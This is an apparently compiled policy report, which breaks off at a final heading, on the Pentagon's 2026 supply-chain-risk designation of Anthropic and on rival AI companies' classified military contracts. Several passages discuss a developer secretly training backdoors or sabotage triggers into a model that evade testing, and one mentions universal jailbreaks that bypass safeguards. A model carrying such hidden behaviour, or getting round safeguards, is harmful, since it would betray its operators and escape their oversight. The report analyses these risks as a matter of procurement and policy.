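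Anthropic received two letters on Wednesday 4 March, one for each statute. The letter under section 4713 applied every permitted measure to all the company's products covered by the law, and gave no reasons. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here" and that he was running out of time. The next day the Pentagon announced that the designation was "effective immediately". Toropin (2026) called the move unprecedented in an Associated Press report.

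On 4 March The Information, a technology news site, published a leaked memorandum in which Amodei attacked OpenAI and said that Anthropic was out of favour partly because it had not supported Trump. Semafor's sources gave the leak as another reason for the timing, saying that it infuriated the administration and encouraged it to carry out its threat. The leak may have hardened attitudes, but it cannot explain the determinations if their date of 3 March is right. The district court found no sign that the Pentagon knew of the memorandum by then.

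The Pentagon did not give Anthropic the documents behind the designations until 19 March, ten days after the company sued. They included Hegseth's written determination, in which he used the urgency exception in section 4713. He explained this in a single sentence, stating that "an urgent national security interest" required immediate action.

Waiting 30 days for a reply would have added little to a risk that the Pentagon had already decided to accept. There was a possible case for urgency, because the military was using Claude to help identify targets in the war with Iran, according to Fortune (2026), and a department that had lost confidence in a supplier might want to stop new purchases at once while it replaced the old ones. But the Pentagon was going to keep Claude running for up to six months, and it was still negotiating with Anthropic on the day it delivered the letters.

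Hegseth also stated that no less intrusive measures were reasonably available. Section 3252 required him to tell Congress which ones he had considered and why they were inadequate, but he did neither in his six identical letters to congressional committees. The Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic, asked its main contractors to drop the company as a subcontractor, or limited the exclusion to work connected with surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its lawyers later said that ordinary purchasing rules could not deal properly with Anthropic as a subcontractor. This concern was relevant because Claude had reached the military mostly through other companies, but Michael did not mention it in his memorandum.

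### The Michael memorandum

The four-page Michael memorandum contains nearly all of the Pentagon's reasoning. Michael wrote that during the talks Anthropic had gone from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to "an unacceptable national security threat."

Michael argued that by insisting on limits stricter than the law, Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" over the military, and that this alone met the definition in section 3252. This is his weakest legal argument, because a supplier that openly refuses a contract term is not sabotaging anything, and the customer can buy from someone else. Michael also said Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operational decisions, a claim he later traced to the disputed meeting of 4 December.

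Michael feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation "if it feels that its 'redlines' are crossed". If true, this would justify very strong measures, since soldiers could lose, in the middle of a fight, a system they relied on. But he did not explain how Anthropic would do it, and the company's evidence that it cannot reach a deployed model went unanswered. The government retreated from the claim in stages. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael still thought it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the danger of updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers had told the court that access to deployed models was "not DoW's true concern".

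Michael wrote that Claude's performance might "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. Deployed copies of Claude do not change, so this could happen only with a new model.

**Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors.** A backdoor is a concealed way of controlling a system or changing its behaviour. Michael warned that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and in his podcast appearance he described a rogue developer who could "poison the model". The lawyers eventually based their case in San Francisco on the fear that Anthropic could secretly train unwanted behaviour into a new version before delivering it.

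This is Michael's best argument, because nobody can read a large model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) the way an engineer reads ordinary software, and testers can try only a small share of the situations a model will meet. A model trained to fail in some rare circumstance might therefore pass. Anthropic answers that the Pentagon tests every new model before using it, and the Pentagon offered no evidence that these tests would miss such a change. Nor did it report any tampering in its audit of the Anthropic software it already had. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model of this kind. OpenAI, Google or xAI could train a model to fail in the same way, so to single out Anthropic the Pentagon needed a reason to think that Anthropic was more likely to do so.

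Michael argued that Anthropic had become hostile. He wrote that it had "opted to publicly spat with DoW", had used the negotiations for its own public relations, and had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also cited its question about the overseas operation. The charitable version of this argument is that Anthropic's leaders have repeatedly said they believe certain military uses are wrong, that people with strong moral convictions may act on them, and that the Pentagon did not have to wait until they did.

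Anthropic replies that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms without complaint and then secretly tampered with the model. This is persuasive as far as Anthropic's public statements go, because they are poor evidence of a plan that depends on secrecy. The Pentagon was also still seeking Anthropic's signature on an "any lawful use" term two days after Michael finished his memorandum, even though that signature would not have made the model safe if Anthropic could not be trusted to deliver an untampered one.

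### The order to remove Anthropic's products

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed the removal order. Most sources date it 6 March, though the district court gives 5 March. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, the Pentagon distributed the order to senior leaders the following Monday, the day Anthropic filed its lawsuits.

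Davies told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and lists of approved products within 180 days. Contracting officers had to write the restriction into current and future contracts. The Hill reports that companies had until 2 September to stop using the products on work tied to Pentagon contracts. Davies warned that adversaries could "exploit vulnerabilities" in the department's operations, whereas Michael identified Anthropic itself as the threat in his memorandum.

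She alone could grant exemptions. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quotes her conditions: the work had to be "mission-critical", directly support national security operations and have "no viable alternative". A Pentagon office seeking an exemption also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. The exemptions made sense for a department that depended on Claude, but they meant Claude might stay longest in the most sensitive work, where sabotage would do the most harm.

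Davies issued a nearly identical memorandum on 2 April, the day a preliminary injunction in the San Francisco case took effect. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the main change in wording was that she no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Because the 180 days started again, the deadline moved to 29 September.

### What the measures asked of one contractor

Suppose an engineering company is writing software that helps a naval command centre track ships. The finished software will include Claude, which Anthropic supplies as a formal subcontractor. The company's programmers also use Claude under an ordinary licence to write code, and its finance office uses it to check the payroll.

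Trump's post addressed only federal agencies, so it placed no direct requirement on the company. But the Navy would have to phase out Claude and would presumably want software without it. Hegseth's post required the company to stop all three uses on 27 February, including the payroll subscription, because that was also commercial activity with Anthropic.

Under section 3252 the company would have to remove Claude from the finished software, since a system for commanding forces is a national security system. Its programmers could still use Claude to write the code. According to Wiley Connect, the Justice Department told the San Francisco court that this designation did not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software, even for a national security system. It did not affect the company's use of Claude for payroll either.

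Section 4713 would also stop the programmers from using Claude on Pentagon contracts. The government told the court in Washington that contractors may not use Anthropic's products "while working on Department contracts", which covers tools used to do the work as well as parts of what is delivered. The finance office could keep using Claude for payroll, which is not work on a Pentagon contract. Davies's order made the same distinction but gave the company until September to comply.

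| Use of Claude | Hegseth's post | Section 3252 | Section 4713 and the removal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the naval software | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Writing code for the project | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Checking the payroll | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |

The company could not have drawn up this table in early March. It had seen Hegseth's post and then the announcement of a designation, but not the designation's text. The government's lawyers explained the limits of section 3252 only after Anthropic had sued. Meanwhile, several law firms told clients that contractors might do best to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. A company that earned most of its money from the Navy had little reason to risk that income for a payroll tool, and might well have dropped Claude altogether.

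The San Francisco injunction suspended both posts and the section 3252 designation, and the General Services Administration restored Anthropic's products the next day. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to MeriTalk, the result was that contractors could not use Claude in their work with the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere. The engineering company's programmers would still have had to stop using Claude, but its finance office could have continued.

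### Cancelled contracts and predicted losses

The Pentagon cancelled its July 2025 agreement with Anthropic, and the company also lost business outside defence. One Anthropic partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, many of them worried about being associated with the company.

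Anthropic told the San Francisco court that if the measures stayed in force, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. It predicted that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, and its forecasts assumed that every measure would stand, including a ban on commercial dealings that the government later declined to defend. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but that growth came after the injunction had suspended most of the measures, so it is weak evidence of what all of them together would have done.

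Trade associations told the same court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and feared that the government could treat them the same way without any prior findings. Some lawyers had expected the designation to collapse quickly. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), writing in Lawfare on 2 March, before the formal determinations, called it "political theater" and "a show of force that will not stick". Rozenshtein later filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic. Their prediction proved right about section 3252 in August but wrong about section 4713 in September.

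## What OpenAI, xAI and Google agreed to before May

While the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to give up the two limits, it was negotiating with three competitors to put their models on classified networks. xAI signed in February, a few days before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI signed on the day of the deadline, and Google signed on 27 April. All three accepted the "any lawful use" term in some form. OpenAI and Google also got wording about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but critics doubt that it forbids much.

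### xAI's agreement

A Pentagon official confirmed the agreement with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 23 February, the day before Hegseth met Amodei. According to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard and did not respond to requests for comment. The deal gave the Pentagon a possible substitute for Claude, although defence officials admitted that replacing it would be very difficult.

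Neither xAI nor the Pentagon has published any of their agreement, and the press reports mention no use that xAI ruled out. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, wrote on X that the Pentagon's contracts with xAI and OpenAI referred to "certain existing legal authorities" and included "certain mutually agreed upon safety mechanisms". Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its AI models* quotes him as saying this was the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected".

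### OpenAI's agreement of 27 February

On 23 February, one of Axios's sources said OpenAI was still "not close" to a deal, and another was not sure the company would accept "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon had gone back to OpenAI "with a new sense of urgency", and they reached an agreement on 27 February. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, reported that the deal came hours after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and OpenAI held an all-staff meeting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later called the deal "definitely rushed" and admitted it "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

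Altman announced the agreement on X, writing that OpenAI's most important principles included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and "human responsibility for the use of force", and that the agreement contained both. The next day OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which quoted two paragraphs of the contract and listed three "red lines". These barred the use of OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system that scores citizens.

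OpenAI also took Anthropic's side on some points. It told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle its dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic "could not reach this deal". If Lewin is right that Anthropic turned down the same compromise, Anthropic probably thought the wording was too weak to protect the two limits.

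### The wording on weapons

OpenAI's contract provides that its model "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This condition removes most of the restriction, because neither federal law nor Directive 3000.09 requires a person to approve each attack. In the earlier example of armed drones patrolling enemy territory, Anthropic's limit would forbid using Claude to choose the targets, but OpenAI's clause apparently would not forbid using its model for this as long as the drones had passed their reviews.

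The third red line has the same weakness, because the contract rules out only the high-stakes decisions that already require a human's approval. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* points out that Altman's phrase "human responsibility" could mean only that someone is accountable after the fact.

If an officer broke the Pentagon's own rules on human control, that would ordinarily be an internal matter, but the clause would also make it a breach of contract on which OpenAI could act. OpenAI says the contract also fixes the rules as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen them later. The published text only partly supports this. It gives the date of the 2023 directive, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date, and the Pentagon could argue that this means whatever policy is in force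 at the time.

OpenAI relies more on where its models run. They are available only through the cloud, not on "edge devices", which are computers in the field, such as one on board a drone. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. Keeping the model in the cloud does make it impractical for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but it does not prevent all autonomous weapons. A drone with a good connection could send its pictures to a data centre and receive orders back, or a model in a data centre could choose the targets before the drone took off.

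### The wording on surveillance, before and after 2 March

The original contract barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". The authorities were existing surveillance laws and Pentagon directives. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* found several loopholes. The Pentagon might not regard records it buys from data brokers as "private information", and almost any internal rule would make monitoring "constrained". The phrase "as consistent with these authorities" also tied the ban to the same laws under which the Pentagon already buys such data.

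Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, wrote that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to collect and analyse commercial data on a large scale, although the Defense Intelligence Agency had already admitted buying phone-location data. She later conceded that OpenAI "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets". She maintained that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance, but did not respond when Transformer pressed her to show where.

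After the criticism, Altman approached Michael, and on 2 March OpenAI announced two additional clauses. The first bars the Pentagon, "consistent with applicable laws", from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this ban covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI said the Pentagon had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

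This was a considerable change, because buying and analysing such data is generally legal. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called it "a significant improvement" on surveillance but noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons, according to Fortune (2026). In the earlier example of a counterintelligence office that buys a whole city's location and browsing records, the Pentagon could have argued under the February wording that the records were not private and that its own rules were a constraint. It would have a much harder time explaining under the March wording why this was not deliberate monitoring with bought data.

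The office could still try to get around the clause. "Consistent with applicable laws" might mean that the clause bans only what the law already bans. The office could also rely on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", because intelligence agencies have long distinguished the people they target from those whose data they gather "incidentally". It could say that it was looking for foreign agents and had searched everyone else's records only to find them. This excuse would be less useful against Anthropic's limit, which depends on how many people are under surveillance, not on what the analyst intended. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) raised the problem in letters to Hegseth and Altman on 23 March, citing the surveillance specialist Jake Laperruque's view that the two words could "dramatically undercut" the clause. A former Pentagon official called the caveats a "get out of jail free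 card" in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026).

OpenAI's terms look stricter than Anthropic's in two respects. The new clauses omit the word "mass", so as written they also protect a single American from surveillance. OpenAI also says the NSA may not use its service at all. Anthropic was willing to let the agency use Claude on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Transformer. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept he did not believe OpenAI's contract excluded the NSA, because that would keep the company out of intelligence work on the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

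The March additions also cast doubt on the Pentagon's account of its talks with Anthropic. Those talks broke down on 27 February, largely over bulk commercial data. Michael wrote that weekend that Anthropic had wanted to stop the department from using "any *PUBLIC* database", which he said would hurt military readiness. A day later, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon had accepted a clause about bought data. Either the Pentagon had softened its position, or it interprets the clause so narrowly that it changes little.

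### Who judges a breach

The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's model for "all lawful purposes", and the Pentagon's own lawyers will usually be the first to decide what is lawful. Altman told employees on 3 March that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the technology, according to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if it disagreed, "as with any contract", but it would first have to find out about the breach. It says it will be able to check independently that nobody crosses its red lines, and that staff with security clearances will be "in the loop". Warren asked Altman what those employees could see on systems where even cleared people can access only what their own work requires. She also asked whether they would learn of a use before or only after it happened, and whether they could stop it.

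Termination would also require OpenAI to withdraw its service from the whole department over what might be one office's misconduct. The Pentagon could retaliate, as it did against Anthropic for refusing its terms, before any breach had occurred. OpenAI might well decide not to terminate if it were unsure that a breach had occurred.

### OpenAI's claim to have stronger safeguards than Anthropic

OpenAI said its agreement "has more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". It argued that other companies had loosened the restrictions in their models for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI would keep "full discretion" over its "safety stack", the technical protections around a model. These include classifiers, separate programs that check how people use the model.

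The comparison is fair on one important point, enforcement. Claude Gov refuses less than ordinary Claude, and Anthropic cannot see whether Claude Gov's users follow the usage policy, so its bans depend on the customer's honesty. If OpenAI really can run and update its own safeguards on classified networks, it has a better chance of noticing a forbidden use, and perhaps of blocking it.

This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Michael had warned that Anthropic might interfere with a deployed model, although Anthropic could not access it. OpenAI says it has continuing control over part of its system, yet the Pentagon signed with it. The Pentagon could answer that it trusted OpenAI more, or that OpenAI had promised to allow every lawful use and so had no right to interfere with one.

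That second answer would weaken OpenAI's claim. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement law, raised this problem when she asked, "If the safety stack blocks a lawful use, which provision controls?" If OpenAI may block such a use, its red lines could mean more than the contract's wording suggests. Otherwise, the safety stack can enforce little beyond existing law and whatever the March clauses add. The part of the contract that might settle this is secret.

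The technical protections may also fail. Transformer noted that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute had reported finding "universal jailbreaks" for every system they tested. These methods bypass a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. A determined military customer could presumably find them too.

Contract papers released in September raised further doubts. The Intercept, a news site that is suing OpenAI over copyright, obtained them through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. In one, the Pentagon asked for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was a draft that it had rejected, and the Pentagon said no active contract with OpenAI contained the phrase. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew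 the confirmation within hours and later said the document was not final. The denials may well be true, since agencies do sometimes release the wrong papers. But the signed amendment of 27 February has a section with the same heading, and the government blacked out all of its text.

### Google's agreement

Google amended its July 2025 contract to give the Pentagon access to its models for classified work. It signed the amendment on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The new terms allow use for "any lawful government purpose".

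The terms are classified, and nearly everything known about them comes from an anonymous source who spoke to The Information. The Decoder reports that, according to this source, the contract describes the system as "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Bullock said the fuller phrase, "is not intended for, and should not be used for", has no legal weight. Under that wording, such uses would be unwelcome but would not break the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, added that "appropriate human oversight" need not require a person to act between the choice of a target and the firing. The phrase about oversight may also apply to surveillance, in which case mass surveillance would be acceptable if an official supervised it.

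The contract reportedly gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", which addresses Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its own safety settings. OpenAI had asked for every company to have the same terms, so either the Pentagon did not offer OpenAI's terms to Google or Google did not insist on them.

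Google can still choose which projects to join. While it was signing this deal, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms after an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. The withdrawal did not restrict how the Pentagon could use Google's models on its own networks.

The table compares the wording with Anthropic's. It omits xAI because none of that company's terms are public.

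| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Banned, even where lawful | No "intentional" domestic surveillance, including with bought data, "consistent with applicable laws" | "Not intended" |
| Weapons that choose and attack targets alone | Banned | Banned only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Not intended" without "appropriate human oversight" |
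| Safeguards once the model is in use | Anthropic has no access | OpenAI says it runs and updates them | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
| If the Pentagon breaks the terms | Ordinary contract remedies | OpenAI says it could terminate | Unknown, but no veto over lawful decisions |

### The texts that remain secret

By September, The Intercept had more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. They include OpenAI's amendment of 27 February, under which the company's engineers may work alongside military staff, including in the combatant commands that run US operations around the world. The government redacted all of the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) notes that the documents released for xAI and Google have no such section. However, the government had not yet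 handed over those companies' agreements for classified use, which may contain one.

The March additions are public only as OpenAI quoted them. On 3 March OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on the language but not formally signed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). In September OpenAI said its signed agreement contained all three red lines, but the public cannot check the final wording, the definitions, or whether the exclusion of the NSA is binding. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clarify matters only by releasing the contract.

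Congress had not seen the texts either. In a second letter to Hegseth, dated 6 July, Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given no details beyond the permission for "lawful operational use". She asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February, how xAI's differed, and whether the Pentagon had offered any company contract language that it had refused to offer Anthropic. Without the contracts and drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic rejected the terms OpenAI accepted or was never offered them. They also cannot tell whether xAI kept any limits.

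### Protests by employees

OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025. Many employees joined while those bans were in place.

OpenAI's February deal provoked what Fortune called a wave of backlash inside and outside the company. Some employees wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract and share their conclusions with concerned staff. The criticism had some effect, since OpenAI returned to the Pentagon within days and obtained the March clauses.

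On 27 April, more than 560 Google employees published an open letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse this kind of classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The Decoder puts the number at over 600. Google signed that afternoon. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, complained publicly that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Some employees of Anthropic's rivals also supported Anthropic in court.

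A similar protest had worked in 2018. After thousands of employees objected to Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage, Google decided not to renew its contract. This time management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the military and would continue to do so. Part of the difference, according to Fortune (2026), was that Google could now point to other companies that had accepted the same "any lawful purpose" language and argue that refusing it carried serious legal and business risks. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic two months earlier had shown how large those risks could be.

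## The agreements of 1 May 2026 and why Anthropic was not among them

By the end of April the Pentagon had agreements with three of Anthropic's competitors to use their models on classified networks. On the morning of Friday 1 May it issued a press release naming seven companies, SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Hours later the office of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote on X that Oracle had "officially agreed to join", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

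The Pentagon then revised the release, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, to name all eight companies. It wrote that they would deploy their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", and described the purposes only in general terms, such as helping to "augment warfighter decision-making". The Miami Herald's *Pentagon makes deals with AI companies to expand classified work*, which reprints a New York Times report, gives more concrete possible uses, including drawing up lists of possible strike targets and searching huge quantities of data for intelligence.

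Some reports name xAI where the Pentagon named SpaceX, but they mean the same supplier. *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (Tamsut, 2026) reported on 3 February that SpaceX was buying xAI. When xAI reached its classified agreement later that month, most people still called it xAI. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) uses a third name, "Starshield AI", for the supplier of Grok.

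The list did not grow over the summer. Warren cited the same eight companies in her July letter to Hegseth, and the Pentagon's release still listed only those eight in August. On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, but that platform is for unclassified work, and both suppliers were already on the May list.

### What each company supplies

| Company | Main contribution | Position before 1 May |
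|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed models (ChatGPT) | Classified agreement since 27 February |
| Google | Closed models (Gemini) | Classified agreement since 27 April |
| SpaceX | Closed models (Grok) | Classified agreement since February, through xAI |
| Nvidia | Open models (Nemotron) | New to classified work |
| Reflection | Open models, none yet released | New to classified work |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing | Already worked on classified systems |
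| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing | Already worked on classified systems |
| Oracle | Cloud computing | Joined the list later on 1 May |

Developers of closed models keep the weights secret, while developers of open models publish them so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, but TechSpot reports that its agreement centres on its Nemotron models. The three cloud companies build some AI themselves, but their main role is to provide the secure data centres where models run.

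Only Nvidia and Reflection were clearly new to this kind of work. OpenAI confirmed to the Associated Press that its agreement was the one it had announced two months earlier. Amazon and Microsoft had long worked with the military on classified systems, and AP reported in *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* that it was not clear whether the new agreements changed much for them. The New York Times considered the cloud agreements less significant than the earlier ones with OpenAI and Google, because agreements with model developers will determine how the Pentagon can use AI in war. Most of the agreements useful to an office that needed to replace Claude that spring were already in place.

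Michael has said that he wants open models as an "American alternative" to the free models from Chinese companies. They would also solve part of the problem he had with Anthropic. Once the Pentagon has a copy of an open model, its engineers can retrain it to refuse less, and the developer has no practical way to take it back. A licence could still forbid some uses, but the Pentagon would depend much less on the developer's cooperation.

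Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that open models are also safer because users can inspect them. This is only partly true, because users can see a model's published weights without being able to understand them. Michael's fear of a "black box" therefore applies to Nemotron too, although the Pentagon could at least retrain the model on its own.

Reflection is the most surprising name on the list, because in May it had not yet released a model. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded the company, which raised $2 billion in October 2025. Its backers include Nvidia and, according to PYMNTS, 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm in which Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, is a partner and investor. Warren asked Hegseth why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection and whether any official had been in touch with Trump Jr. about it. She offered no evidence that he was involved. Reflection's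 spokeswoman described the agreement as a "shared understanding" and a "first step", which suggests something less than a contract to deliver a working product.

### The meaning of "lawful operational use"

The Pentagon did not define this phrase in its release. The New York Times reported that the companies had agreed to "any lawful use", the term Hegseth had made compulsory in January. Under that term, an officer with a new use for a model needs to know whether the law and the department's own rules allow it, but does not have to consult the supplier's usage policy.

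This makes little difference for most military work, which Anthropic's terms already allowed. The terms differ over the two limits, where the law leaves the Pentagon a good deal of freedom.

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) that the Pentagon was smart to put the word "lawful" near the top of the announcement, given the recent anxiety about military AI. The word will reassure people who worry that the military might break the law, but it does not address Amodei's concern that the law itself allows too much surveillance.

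Later in the release, the Pentagon praised developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities" for its missions. It did not mention Anthropic, but the phrase sounds like a criticism of the company for refusing to allow two uses.

The contracts may contain more than the standard term. People briefed on the negotiations told the New York Times that at least some of the companies had obtained safeguards "akin to what Anthropic sought" on drones and surveillance. A source who did not identify the company involved told the Associated Press that the wording of one agreement calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for uses consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties.

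These clauses may be weaker than they sound, like some of the wording in OpenAI's and Google's agreements. The Pentagon could accept both clauses and still use the model for anything the law allows, whereas the two limits would rule out some lawful uses.

### Approval for the networks, and contracts still unfinished

A company with approval for Impact Levels 6 and 7 may run its AI on the Pentagon's classified cloud systems. Staff with the right clearance can then ask a model to summarise a classified report or compare it with others, which they may not do on an ordinary commercial service. The approval concerns security, and it neither requires any military office to use the model nor determines what the office may use it for.

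The eight companies probably did not all have this approval on 1 May. The Pentagon described a plan, writing that they "will provide resources to deploy" their products at both levels. DefenseScoop could not establish whether every company already had authorisation, because the Pentagon did not answer its request for more information. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were under contract while others were still working out the details.

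Industry participants cited by PYMNTS said, however, that bringing an AI system onto classified networks used to take 18 months or more but took less than three months after the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic. If they are right, a company without approval in May could have had it by August.

There was also some confusion about whether staff would get the new tools through GenAI.mil. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026) reported that they would. But GenAI.mil handles data only up to Level 5, and the Pentagon had mentioned it in the release as an example of its progress. The Pentagon wrote that 1.3 million people had used the platform in five months, "cutting many tasks from months to days". Warren objected that usage figures are poor evidence that AI works well.

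The Pentagon announced no prices or starting dates and published none of the contracts. Warren asked Hegseth to provide the full text of all eight by 20 July. She also asked whether the terms were identical, how the Pentagon had selected the companies, and whether it had failed to reach agreement with any company besides Anthropic.

### Michael's case for several suppliers

Michael explained the agreements on CNBC the same morning. He said the Pentagon had learned that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and that the partner it had relied on "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted". So it had found several suppliers of closed models, open models and cloud computing. He did not name Anthropic in these remarks, but he clearly meant it, because Claude had been the only frontier model on the classified networks. Anthropic did not respond when the New York Times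 asked for comment.

There is a strong case for having several suppliers. Michael made it more fully in September, when he told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". AI companies overtake one another every few months. If the Pentagon had chosen only Google's Gemini and Gemini had fallen behind, he said, troops would have been left with inferior tools (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

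Kahn agreed that the move was necessary and called it "long overdue". She added that people who can put the same question to several models learn where each is weak. This may protect them against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too easily, although she thought they would also need training.

These are good reasons to add eight companies, but not to leave out Anthropic. The Pentagon's earlier plans for a range of suppliers had included it. The Pentagon gave contracts to Anthropic and three other AI companies in the summer of 2025, and in December its officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would join Gemini on GenAI.mil. A department that wants to be able to switch to whichever model is best should want access to all the leading ones. Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters that they considered Anthropic's tools better than the alternatives and were reluctant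 to give them up, according to Dawn's *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026).

The new suppliers strengthened the Pentagon's bargaining position. In February, cutting off Anthropic would have meant losing the only frontier model on its classified networks. By May it had other models to move to, though the New York Times reported technical problems with the move, and intelligence analysts still depended on Claude. Having several suppliers let the Pentagon do without Anthropic, but it still needed another reason to do so.

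### Whether the designation barred an agreement

On 1 May, Anthropic was still designated a supply-chain risk under section 4713, although the injunction in the San Francisco case had suspended its designation under a separate law, section 3252. Michael was therefore right when he told CNBC that day that Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk. Washington Technology reported that a judge had blocked the government's measures, and a reader who knew only that could have thought Michael was defying a court.

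The remaining designation was an obstacle to a new agreement. It barred the use of Anthropic's products on Pentagon contracts, so signing one with Anthropic itself would have made little sense while the designation applied. But Hegseth had made the designation and could withdraw or narrow it, whereas the Pentagon would have had to obey a ban passed by Congress.

Officials kept dealing with Anthropic after the designation. Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language five days after Hegseth publicly declared Anthropic a risk. He announced the next day that there was no active negotiation, but Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reported an effort in late March to restart the talks quietly. In late April Trump said that Anthropic was "shaping up". In May, according to Business Today (2026), the Pentagon was deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model that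 is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, while planning to phase out the company's other tools.

### The refused term as the main cause

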